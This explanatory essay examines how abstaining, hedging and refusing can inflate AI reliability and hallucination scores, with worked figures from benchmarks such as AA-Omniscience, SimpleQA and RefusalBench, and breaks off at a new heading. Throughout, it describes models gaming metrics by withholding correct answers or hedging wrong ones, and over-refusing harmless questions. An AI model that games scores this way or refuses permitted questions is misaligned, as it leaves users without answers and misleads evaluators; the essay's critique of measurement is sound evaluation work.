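# How hedging, abstention and refusal can inflate AI reliability scores

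## What reliability means, and why saying less can score well

A reliability score for an AI system is a number meant to show how far users can depend on the system's output. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to questions or, as "agents", carry out tasks step by step. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers and companies run the system on the whole set, mark each response and report a summary, such as the share of answers that were correct or the share of dangerous requests that the system refused.

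People care about these numbers because language models hallucinate, meaning they make mistakes in fluent, confident prose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. A system can make fewer mistakes by knowing more or by answering less, and many scores improve in the same way in either case.

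### What can happen to a question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed. The correct answer is 1879, and "1897" would be wrong. "Some time in the late nineteenth century, perhaps 1879 or 1880" is a hedge, an answer weakened by vague wording, several alternatives or expressed doubt. "I don't know" is an abstention, in which the system gives no answer and says it doesn't know or isn't sure enough. If the system replies that it cannot discuss fatal accidents, that is a refusal, which is based on safety or policy and doesn't show whether the system knows the date. Because the question is harmless, this refusal is also a fault, which researchers call over-refusal.

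Published work defines hedging, abstention and refusal differently. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, with no separate category for hedges. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for a range of responses, from expressions of doubt and cautious disclaimers to refusals on grounds of harm. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) treats safety refusals as a separate category that belongs on safety benchmarks, not in capability tests. That separation is worth keeping because users learn something about the limits of the system's knowledge from an abstention, but only about its policy from a refusal.

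A response can also abstain and still contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that do not exist, includes a manual check of 64 responses that abstained. Of these, 23 also made specific factual claims about something related, and 11 (17.2% of the 64) contained false information. An evaluator who counts all 64 only as abstentions will miss those errors.

### Three senses of "reliable"

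Someone who calls a system reliable may mean that it is seldom wrong. They may mean that it is calibrated, or honest about its uncertainty, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. Or they may mean that it is safe, in that it does not assist with dangerous requests and does little damage when it fails. A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, it can be wrong half the time but honest about its uncertainty. A system can also easily appear reliable in each sense. It can avoid errors by abstaining from anything difficult, appear calibrated by attaching the same cautious probability to every answer, or appear safe by refusing whatever looks sensitive.

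None of the three senses of reliability requires getting the job done. When people call a car reliable, they take for granted that it gets driven, but an evaluator has to make that requirement explicit. Work by Rabanser and colleagues shows why this matters. Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering, they divide the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they define twelve metrics that are independent of accuracy by design. This separation is useful because accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random just as often, and people can work around the first far more easily.

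Under Rabanser and colleagues' formulas, an agent that fails every task in the same way and reports zero confidence each time gets full marks for outcome consistency and predictability. Outcome consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed, so it equals 1 when *p* = 0. Predictability is one minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The gap is always zero for this agent, so its predictability score is also 1. If it fails by doing nothing, it will probably break no safety rule either. It gets no credit only on the robustness metrics, which divide accuracy under disturbed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and are undefined when both are zero. Rabanser and colleagues offer their metrics as a complement to accuracy and plot reliability against it, which makes the useless agent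 easy to spot, but it would look excellent if only its consistency and predictability scores were reported.

### Two opposite incentives

Here *p* is the probability that the system is right if it answers a given question. Under plain accuracy (correct answers divided by all questions), answering scores *p* on average, while abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing is therefore never worse than abstaining, however small *p* is. In OpenAI's example, a system that doesn't know a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it says "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, a system that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. For this reason, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) holds accuracy scores partly responsible for confident falsehoods.

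If the score instead counts wrong answers, the incentive reverses. Answering adds 1 − *p* errors on average and abstaining adds none, so abstaining is never worse, even for a system that is 99% sure. Similarly, if a test measures refusal rates only on dangerous requests, a system that refused every request on every subject would score perfectly. Under all of these scores, the best policy is the same whatever the value of *p*, whereas a user would want the system to answer when *p* is high and hold back when it is low.

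Models differ considerably in how often they abstain. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities from a knowledge graph, the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of entities correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. The difference comes from abstentions, which by subtraction made up about 31% of Llama's responses and under 3% of Gemma's. The two models are equally accurate, but most users would surely prefer Llama because it gave about half as many false answers. Llama deserves its lower error rate, but a model that withheld right answers along with wrong ones would also have a low error rate. Three stronger models on the same benchmark, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined between 49% and 56% of the questions.

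An invented pair of systems makes the choice harder. Both face the same 1,000 questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 900 | 300 |
| Correct | 720 | 270 |
| Wrong | 180 | 30 |
| Abstained | 100 | 700 |
| Coverage (answered ÷ all questions) | 90% | 30% |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 72% | 27% |
| Selective accuracy (correct ÷ answered) | 80% | 90% |

A's developer can truthfully advertise the higher accuracy, and B's developer can truthfully say that B is right nine times out of ten when it answers. Which is more reliable? A gives 450 more correct answers than B and 150 more wrong ones, or three extra correct answers for each extra wrong one. A student who checks everything against a textbook might welcome that trade, but a pharmacist asking about drug interactions might not. The counts also don't show how A did on the 300 questions that B answered. If those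 were the easy ones, A may have got nearly all of them right.

### What a trivial policy would score

Before trusting a measure, an evaluator can calculate the score that a trivial policy would get. A trivial policy is a rule that ignores the question, such as always abstaining, always refusing or always stating the same probability. If such a rule scores well, a high score is weak evidence of ability. The idea predates computers, and the calculation usually takes about a minute.

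In the spring of 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, stating for each whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
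| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's measure was the percentage of correct forecasts. Adding the 28 tornadoes correctly forecast to the 2,680 correct forecasts of none gives 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every single time, without any study of the weather, would have been right on 2,752 occasions. That is 98.2%. It is also a forecaster who misses all 51 tornadoes. (A forecast of "no tornado" is a definite answer and not an abstention, but it was the answer that took no work and almost never turned out wrong.)

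Percentage correct places Finley's forecasts below a rule that never predicts a tornado, but this doesn't mean he had no skill. That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure, which takes the share of tornado occasions that the forecasts caught and subtracts the share of quiet occasions on which they raised a false alarm. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.523, while a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. Gilbert's alternative, which discounts hits that would have happened by luck, gives Finley 0.216 and the other forecaster zero again. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reports another measure, on which the forecasts were 36% better than chance. These measures give different estimates of Finley's skill, but all of them place his forecasts above a rule that ignores the weather.

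The army later adopted something close to the trivial policy. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ended the programme in 1887 because he believed predictions would eventually do more harm than tornadoes. The first official tornado forecast came in March 1948, five days after a tornado destroyed 117 aircraft at an Oklahoma air base. If silence is counted as a forecast of no tornado, those six decades would probably have scored a higher percentage correct than Finley's forecasts.

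Modern benchmarks have failed the same check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which agents handle requests by changing records in a database. Its designers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks impossible (for example, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket), and an agent passes such a task if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Leaving the ticket alone is the right outcome, but a pass does not show that the agent looked up the rule. The paper turns its findings into a checklist for benchmark builders, and some now apply it to their own work. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reports that its benchmark of office and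 household tasks meets 28 of the 33 items that apply.

Tests of abstention, more than other tests, need to include answerable questions. One experiment in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) consists of 100 questions with no supporting context. Abstaining is always the correct response, so a program that printed "ABSTAIN" 100 times would score 100%. The paper states this limitation and also reports a 50-item test that includes answerable questions. On that test, the method that reduced false answers made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on 10% of answerable items, an error that the first test could not measure.

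A measure can be sound even when a trivial policy, such as always abstaining, scores best on it. Kalai and colleagues found that always abstaining would have outscored all four leading models they tested when a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a correct one gained. With errors that harmful, abstaining really would have been better, so the result shows that the models answered too often.

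### Who acts on the scores

Buyers use reliability scores to choose systems, or soon will. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum reliability scores before it moves an agent from a closed pilot into real use. They also warn that developers who optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. If a firm bought System B for its 90%, its staff would have to handle seven in ten questions themselves. If it bought System A for its 72%, it would receive 180 wrong answers among 720 right ones, with nothing to show which were wrong.

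Kalai and colleagues note that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout a model's development, down to the choice of training data and architecture. OpenAI argues that leaderboards based on accuracy therefore encourage developers to build models that guess. Training can push models just as strongly towards abstaining. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), researchers trained a search agent, a model that looks things up before replying, on mixtures with increasing shares of unanswerable questions. The figures are averages over three benchmarks, and "precision" is the share of answered questions that the agent got right.

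| Unanswerable questions in training | Abstained | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 58.8% |

The first step raised both accuracy and precision. The last step raised precision by one point but lowered accuracy by twelve, and the resulting agent abstained on more than half of its questions. A developer who tracked only precision would have picked that version.

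## Error rates that fall when a system answers less

An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by another number. Published benchmarks use at least three different denominators, and the choice can make a cautious system look twice as good as its rival or sixteen times as good.

### Three denominators

Here are the figures for Systems A and B, the two hypothetical systems given the same 1,000 questions, and for a system that never answers.

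| | System A | System B | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 720 / 180 / 100 | 270 / 30 / 700 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Wrong ÷ answered questions | 20% | 10% | undefined |
| Wrong ÷ all responses that are not correct | 64% | 4% | 0% |

B's error rate is a sixth, a half or about a sixteenth of A's, depending on the row, although the responses are the same in all three. The silent system gets a perfect 0% in two rows and no score in the other, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

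The three fractions divide the number of false answers by different totals. Dividing by all questions gives the chance that a person who asks a question gets a false answer. Dividing by answered questions gives the selective risk, the chance that a given answer is false. Dividing by all responses that aren't correct gives the hallucination rate, which is how often the system states a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Many readers will take that name to mean the share of answers that are false. But a system that answers everything and is right 99% of the time has a hallucination rate of 100%, because all of its failures are wrong answers.

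The fractions also change differently when a system withholds correct answers. Suppose A's developer makes it abstain on 100 more questions that it would have answered correctly, leaving 620 correct answers, 180 wrong ones and 200 abstentions. Users lose 100 correct answers and gain nothing. Errors over all questions stay at 18%, and selective risk rises from 20% to 22.5%, as it should. But the hallucination rate falls from 64% to 47%, because each withheld correct answer adds one to the denominator. Abstaining more lowers the hallucination rate of any system that makes some errors, whichever answers it withholds.

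Selective risk is harder to improve by withholding answers, since it falls only if the withheld answers were less accurate than the system's average. That condition is still easy to meet. System A is right 80% of the time on average, so withholding answers that had a 75% chance of being right would lower its selective risk.

The choice of denominator can change the gap between two models' error rates. On *KGHaluBench*, Gemma-2-9B's error rate over all questions was about twice that of Llama-3.1-8B. Over answered questions, the gap was narrower, at 60% for Gemma and 44% for Llama. Over responses that were not correct, the rates were 96% for Gemma and 49% for Llama.

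*KGHaluBench* reports how often a model gets the whole entity wrong as a share of the questions it answers. GPT-5-mini has the lowest rate of the 25 models, at 7.69%, just below GPT-5 at 8.20%. But GPT-5-mini abstained on half of the questions and GPT-5 on a tenth. Per 100 questions asked, GPT-5-mini gives about 46 acceptable descriptions and 4 wrong ones, while GPT-5 gives about 83 acceptable and 7 wrong. I doubt many users would choose GPT-5-mini on those numbers, despite its lower reported error rate.

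The benchmark's accuracy measure also rewards abstention. Each question covers three facts worth one point each, and abstaining on a question earns one point. A system that always abstained would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models scored, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Ranking Gemma-2-9B below such a system may be fair, since it was wrong more often than right, but it is still odd for an accuracy measure to give a third of full marks for no answers.

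### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes the hallucination rate as part of its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without search tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

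Two of the resulting scores deal with errors:

- Net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, which is only one of many possible weightings. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 was correct more often, at 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% means it got about 49% of all questions wrong, for a net score of around −10.

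Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a model abstaining on every question would score 0 and come fourth. With this penalty for wrong answers, the result is defensible, because 33 of the models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate can't be defended this way, because a model that never answers scores a perfect 0% on it however good the other models are.

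The rate can also mislead when a system still answers many questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of all its responses were wrong answers. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong, yet the paper places it in a group with "higher reliability".

### The MiniCPM5 models

In May 2026 the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with one billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), the model declined the vast majority of questions and scored −1, while models of similar size scored between −70 and −89. Jackson and colleagues thought near-total abstention was unlikely in practice, since the most cautious of their 36 models still attempted 42% of the questions.

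On the September 2026 leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. A 1% rate means that the model gave wrong answers to at most about 1% of the questions. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was −1, so it must have answered almost none correctly.

A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face noticed the ranking, asked whether it was a mistake, and offered to add a state-of-the-art claim to the model's page. OpenBMB, the model's developer, replied that the result was not necessarily a mistake but did not show strong knowledge. It explained that a small model can get a high "non-hallucination" score by often refusing or saying it doesn't know, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered. OpenBMB had left the score out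 of its own publicity for that reason.

Artificial Analysis was more generous and called abstaining "the more honest posture", which is also correct. A model that knows almost none of the answers ought to say so, and one that scores −89 by guessing is much worse. But it is a mistake to treat the 1% error rate as a sign of knowledge.

Its successor, MiniCPM5-2B, answers more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and had a net score of −12. Subtracting the net score from the share correct gives the share wrong, 8 − (−12) = 20%. The table shows the same calculation for Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model with a similar overall ranking, and for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on the September leaderboard.

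| | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5 9B | Claude Fable 5.1 | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 16% | 67% | 0% |
| Net score | −12 | −53 | 43 | 0 |
| Wrong | 20% | 69% | 24% | 0% |
| Selective risk (approximate) | 70% | 81% | 26% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate | 22% | 82% | 73% | 0% |

MiniCPM5-2B's developer could truthfully advertise a non-hallucination rate of 78%, although about seven in ten of the answers the model attempts are wrong. Its overall score would have been 12 points higher if it had answered nothing. Its hallucination rate is less than a third of Claude Fable 5.1's, even though about three in four of Claude Fable 5.1's answers are right.

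However, MiniCPM5-2B deserves some of its credit when compared with Qwen3.5 9B, which gives 8 more correct answers per 100 questions but also 49 more wrong ones. Very few people would want that exchange. The net score reflects this difference reasonably well. The hallucination rate does too, but it doesn't show that both models are usually wrong when they answer.

### The Intelligence Index

The hallucination rate also affects the more prominent Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall score for language models, which is a weighted average of nine evaluations. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate). The net score does not enter the index. The two weights were 8% and 4% in June 2026, rose to 10% and 5% in September, and stayed the same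 in version 5.0 in October. Artificial Analysis also gives the non-hallucination rate a 5% weight in a separate index for finance work.

A system that abstained on every AA-Omniscience question would get all five index points for non-hallucination. Those points can matter a good deal for small models. MiniCPM5-2B scored 15 on the whole index in September, with 3.9 points from its 78% non-hallucination rate and 0.8 from accuracy. Qwen3.5 9B also had an estimated score of 15, but with only about 0.9 points from non-hallucination and 1.6 from accuracy. MiniCPM5-2B's closest competitor among open models with under four billion parameters scored 11.

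Version 5.0 of the index introduced a new edition of the test, AA-Omniscience v1.1. The company cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two editions are not comparable. The formulas are the same, so a new model that declined almost everything could again have the lowest hallucination rate.

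Which models lead Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) depends heavily on the measure. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% |
| 2nd | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% |
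| 3rd | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 | Command A+, 14% |

No model leads on two measures, and none appears in all three columns. The scores imply that Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting gets about 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per 100 questions, Fable gives roughly 9 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores clearly higher when each error deducts a full point. With a half-point deduction, an option that Jackson and colleagues raised for future versions, the two would score about the same.

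Gemini 4 Argon makes very few errors, but its accuracy must be below 50%, since otherwise its net score would have put it in the top three. The published figures don't show how often it abstained when it would have answered correctly.

The index would barely penalise a developer for making a model withhold some of its correct answers. Fable answered 2,040 of the 3,000 questions correctly and 660 wrongly, and the other 300 were partially correct or not attempted. If a model with these results withheld 100 of its correct answers from users, its accuracy would fall from 68% to 64.7%, which would lower its index score by a third of a point. Its hallucination rate would also fall, from 69% to 62%, which would raise the score by almost exactly the same amount.

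### Tests built on unanswerable questions

Researchers who study abstention directly often use questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 such questions. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers made others by deleting necessary facts from mathematics and science problems.

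Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, so a model that always abstains scores 100%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, searched for the best confidence threshold below which one Qwen model should abstain. The threshold it selected made the model abstain every time.

AbstentionBench also contains answerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes this mixture as a safeguard against indiscriminate abstention, but it works only if the evaluator uses a measure that takes the answerable questions into account. Recall is calculated from the unanswerable questions alone. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, falls when a system abstains on answerable questions. In that paper's run, 3,678 of 8,220 questions were unanswerable, so a system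 that always abstained would have 100% recall and 44.7% precision. Its F1, a common average of the two, would be 62%, a respectable-looking score even though the system cannot tell the two kinds of question apart.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured precision and F1 but concentrated on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained when they shouldn't have. That was reasonable for those models, which usually erred by answering too often. Their most striking result, that extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, also appeared in the F1 scores, so it doesn't depend on the focus on recall.

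Training a model to abstain can make it much more cautious but only slightly more accurate when it answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models trained this way on 1,000 questions and gave them retrieved documents to consult. One of them, the three-billion-parameter Trust-Align, abstained on 395 answerable questions. These were only slightly harder than answerable questions overall, since other systems answered 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions. When Trust-Align did answer, it was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for its baseline model. This result may partly reflect a difference in rules, since Trust-Align was trained to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

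A better design scores abstaining when a correct option is available separately from answering when none is. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each of 194 multiple-choice questions in two versions, one with the correct option and one with another wrong option in its place. Abstaining is a mistake in the first version and the only correct response in the second, so a system that always abstains scores exactly 50% across both versions.

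In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to models that answer from documents. Their "refusals" are abstentions in the sense used here, because the model declines when the documents are inadequate. They began with 100 questions that all their leading models could answer, then introduced flaws such as contradictions, missing facts and false premises. A slight flaw leaves the question answerable, while a moderate or severe one should make the model decline and give the right reason. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the model declines, and the missed refusal rate is the share of unanswerable ones that it answers.

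GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, which would look excellent on its own, but it also wrongly declined over 60% of the answerable questions, even though it had answered the original versions correctly. Its F1 score for detecting flaws was still high. About two-thirds of the test items require a refusal, so a system that always declined would score 80%, and GPT-4o's two error rates imply a score of at most about 85%.

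A system gains less by declining every question when it must also give the reason. One that always gave the same reason would be right on only about a sixth of the flawed questions, and GPT-4o identified the correct type of flaw just 54.1% of the time.

Across the models, Muhamed and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between false and missed refusals, so models that made fewer of one mistake tended to make more of the other. This doesn't establish their conclusion that models have to choose between too much caution and too little, because the correlation describes the models that existed in 2025, not a limit on what training can achieve. Claude 4 Sonnet was good at both noticing and naming flaws. It correctly handled 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal when the test used one document, but 36.1% when it used several.

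## Deciding what counts as an answer, a hedge or an abstention

Before calculating an error rate, a grader has to sort the responses. "1912" is clearly an answer and "I don't know" is an abstention, but models often reply with a probable date, a choice of two dates or a vague period. How the grader classifies these replies can change a model's scores considerably. On large benchmarks the grader is usually another language model following written instructions, so the scores can depend heavily on how those instructions are worded.

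### The SimpleQA categories

Many tests of short factual questions borrow their grades from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024. The grader sees the question, the reference answer and the model's response. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, define three grades:

- Correct: the response fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
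- Incorrect: the response contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- Not attempted: the response does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

The "not attempted" category is wider than abstention. It includes "I don't know", refusals on policy grounds, and statements too vague to conflict with the reference answer.

The grader's instructions use the names of Barack Obama's daughters as an example. "Malia" on its own, which implies a complete answer, counts as incorrect. A response that names Malia but admits to being unsure about the other daughter counts as not attempted.

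Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on only two. This is good evidence that the grader works well on ordinary responses, but weaker evidence that it works on unusual ones, which a model might produce in large numbers if its developer trained it to hedge.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later revised the grading instructions for a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tightened them again for 938 questions about Korean culture. Suppose the question is what year the Titanic sank, and the reference answer is 1912. The three sets of instructions would grade four awkward responses roughly as follows.

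| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | KoSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably 1912" | correct | correct | correct |
| "1912 or 1913" | incorrect | not attempted | unclear |
| "The early twentieth century" | not attempted | not attempted | incorrect |
| "1912, but please check this" | correct | correct | correct |

One entry is unclear because the Korean benchmark's instructions conflict. They include a response that offers several names without committing to one as an example of "not attempted", but they also require the grader to mark a response incorrect if it speculates.

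### How a lenient grader gives free passes

Under all three sets of instructions, "probably 1912" counts as correct and "probably 1913" as incorrect, just as they would without the hedge. A lenient grader might accept "probably 1912" but excuse "probably 1913" as an admission of uncertainty, so the model would get credit for correct hedged answers without being penalized for wrong ones.

The hypothetical System A gives 720 correct answers, 180 wrong ones and 100 abstentions. If it began every answer with "probably", the lenient grader would still record 720 correct answers but would count the 180 wrong ones as abstentions, bringing abstentions to 280. System A's selective accuracy would rise from 80% to 100% and its hallucination rate would fall from 64% to zero, even though users would receive the same 180 wrong dates.

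A disclaimer at the end of an answer can have the same effect. Under one rating prompt in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a response must be "factually correct (or clearly marked uncertainty)", as well as relevant and helpful, to get a yes from the judge. Read literally, the prompt lets a model meet the accuracy requirement by adding "but I may be mistaken" to a false statement.

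A response such as "1912 or 1913" needs a different rule. A grader that only looks for the right year somewhere in the response will mark it correct, and would also have to accept a list of every year since 1900. Wei and colleagues' grader marks such answers incorrect. Haas and colleagues instead require the model to commit to one candidate, and count the response as not attempted if it doesn't. They wanted to make listing several guesses useless, and under plain accuracy it does score nothing. But on any measure that counts only errors, the change lets a model that is unsure between two years avoid a penalty by naming both, because the response no longer counts as an error. Neither grade seems quite right, since a user who learns that it was 1912 or 1913 knows much more than before.

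"The early twentieth century" is true, so a grader that checks only for false statements will pass it. The SimpleQA instructions count it as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the answer. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter grading prompt that also counts responses "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted. Ko and colleagues count vague responses as incorrect, which removes the incentive to be vague but scores a true statement the same as a false one.

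For numeric answers, the grader also needs a rule for how close an answer must be. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numeric reference answer where some tolerance made sense. For example, the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This range changed the grade for one model's answer of 8,333 from incorrect to correct.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a Google suite of factuality tests, adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether the response matches the reference answer. The researchers found that this made the grader more accurate, presumably because it no longer had to force doubtful cases into one of the other three grades. The suite also grades each response three times and averages the results.

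### False claims that nobody knows

To find responses that were hard for the SimpleQA grader to classify, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times and read the ones whose grades varied most. In several of these, the model said that the information didn't exist or was hard to find. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The answer is seven, but the model replied that the show never gives an exact number.

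Researchers disagree about whether a response that gives a false reason for not knowing counts as an abstention. Haas and colleagues added more examples of evasive responses so that the grader would consistently mark them as not attempted. Ko and colleagues mark a response incorrect if it invents a reason for not knowing, such as a lack of clear records. Their rule seems better. "I couldn't find it" describes the model's own limits, but "the show never says" is a false statement about the show, and a user who believes it will stop looking.

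Ko and colleagues also tell the grader to mark irrelevant answers and gibberish as incorrect. On one model's outputs, their changes raised the grader's agreement with human experts from 75.27% to 97.58% on whether a response was incorrect or not attempted. The experts presumably shared the researchers' definitions, so the higher agreement shows that the grader learned to apply the rules, but the rules themselves have to be justified by what users need.

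Reclassifying a few responses can change a ranking. On Haas and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of the questions correctly and did not attempt 64.5%, so its selective accuracy was 54.1%, the second highest of 13 models. If a stricter grader moved one in ten of each model's non-attempts to "incorrect", Opus 4's selective accuracy would fall to about 46% and its rank to fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro's selective accuracy would hardly change, because it attempted 98.9% of the questions. Lenient grading can therefore raise selective accuracy most for the models that abstain most.

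### Two ways to count the same replies

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how much this choice matters by coding the same replies twice. In the main experiment, 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families of small open models answered 1,000 short questions. They were told to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. In one coding, a language model graded the replies using SimpleQA-style instructions, and every "not attempted" counted as an abstention. In the other, a reply counted as an abstention if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure".

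On average, 12.7% of replies were abstentions under both codings. The language model grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions although their first sentence did not declare one. In a further 1.6%, the first sentence declared an abstention but the grader found an attempted answer. The abstention rate was therefore about 20% according to the grader and 14% according to the first sentence.

The models behind these averages differ widely. Most abstentions by the OLMo 3 checkpoints were declared, while the other three families almost never declared an abstention at the start. Moon separately tested a reasoning model, OLMo 3 RL-Zero General, on 200 questions. The grader counted 20% of its replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 1%, a difference Moon did not resolve.

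The choice of coding method changed the final score of the released version of OLMo 3. The language model grader and the phrase rule disagreed on 207 of its 1,000 replies. With three points deducted for each wrong answer, the model scored −0.23 per question under the grader and −0.54 under the phrase rule, while always abstaining would have scored zero. Nearly all of the gap between the two scores came from how the methods coded abstentions. The rest came from the methods scoring different versions of the model's answer.

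Moon also compared the codings with human labels, which an AI helped to check as a second rater. On a random sample of 240 replies, the language model grader agreed with the labels 97.1% of the time and the phrase rule 83.8%. The grader is clearly better at recognising replies that contain no answer. The phrase rule measures whether users get a plain "I don't know", which also matters to them because a vague reply is easy to mistake for an answer.

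Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" reduced disagreement between the two codings to 0.4% of replies. But the instruction also made the models abstain far more often, so it changes the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure.

A grader can also count technical failures as abstentions. One early checkpoint of SmolLM3, a small open model, hit the length limit on 99% of its replies, and the grader counted many of these unfinished replies as abstentions. The checkpoint scored +0.16 under the three-point penalty, while all 12 main checkpoints scored below zero. The next stage of training taught the model to reply in the expected format, and its score fell to −1.08. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that this training had made the model much less reliable.

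### What people mean by a hedge

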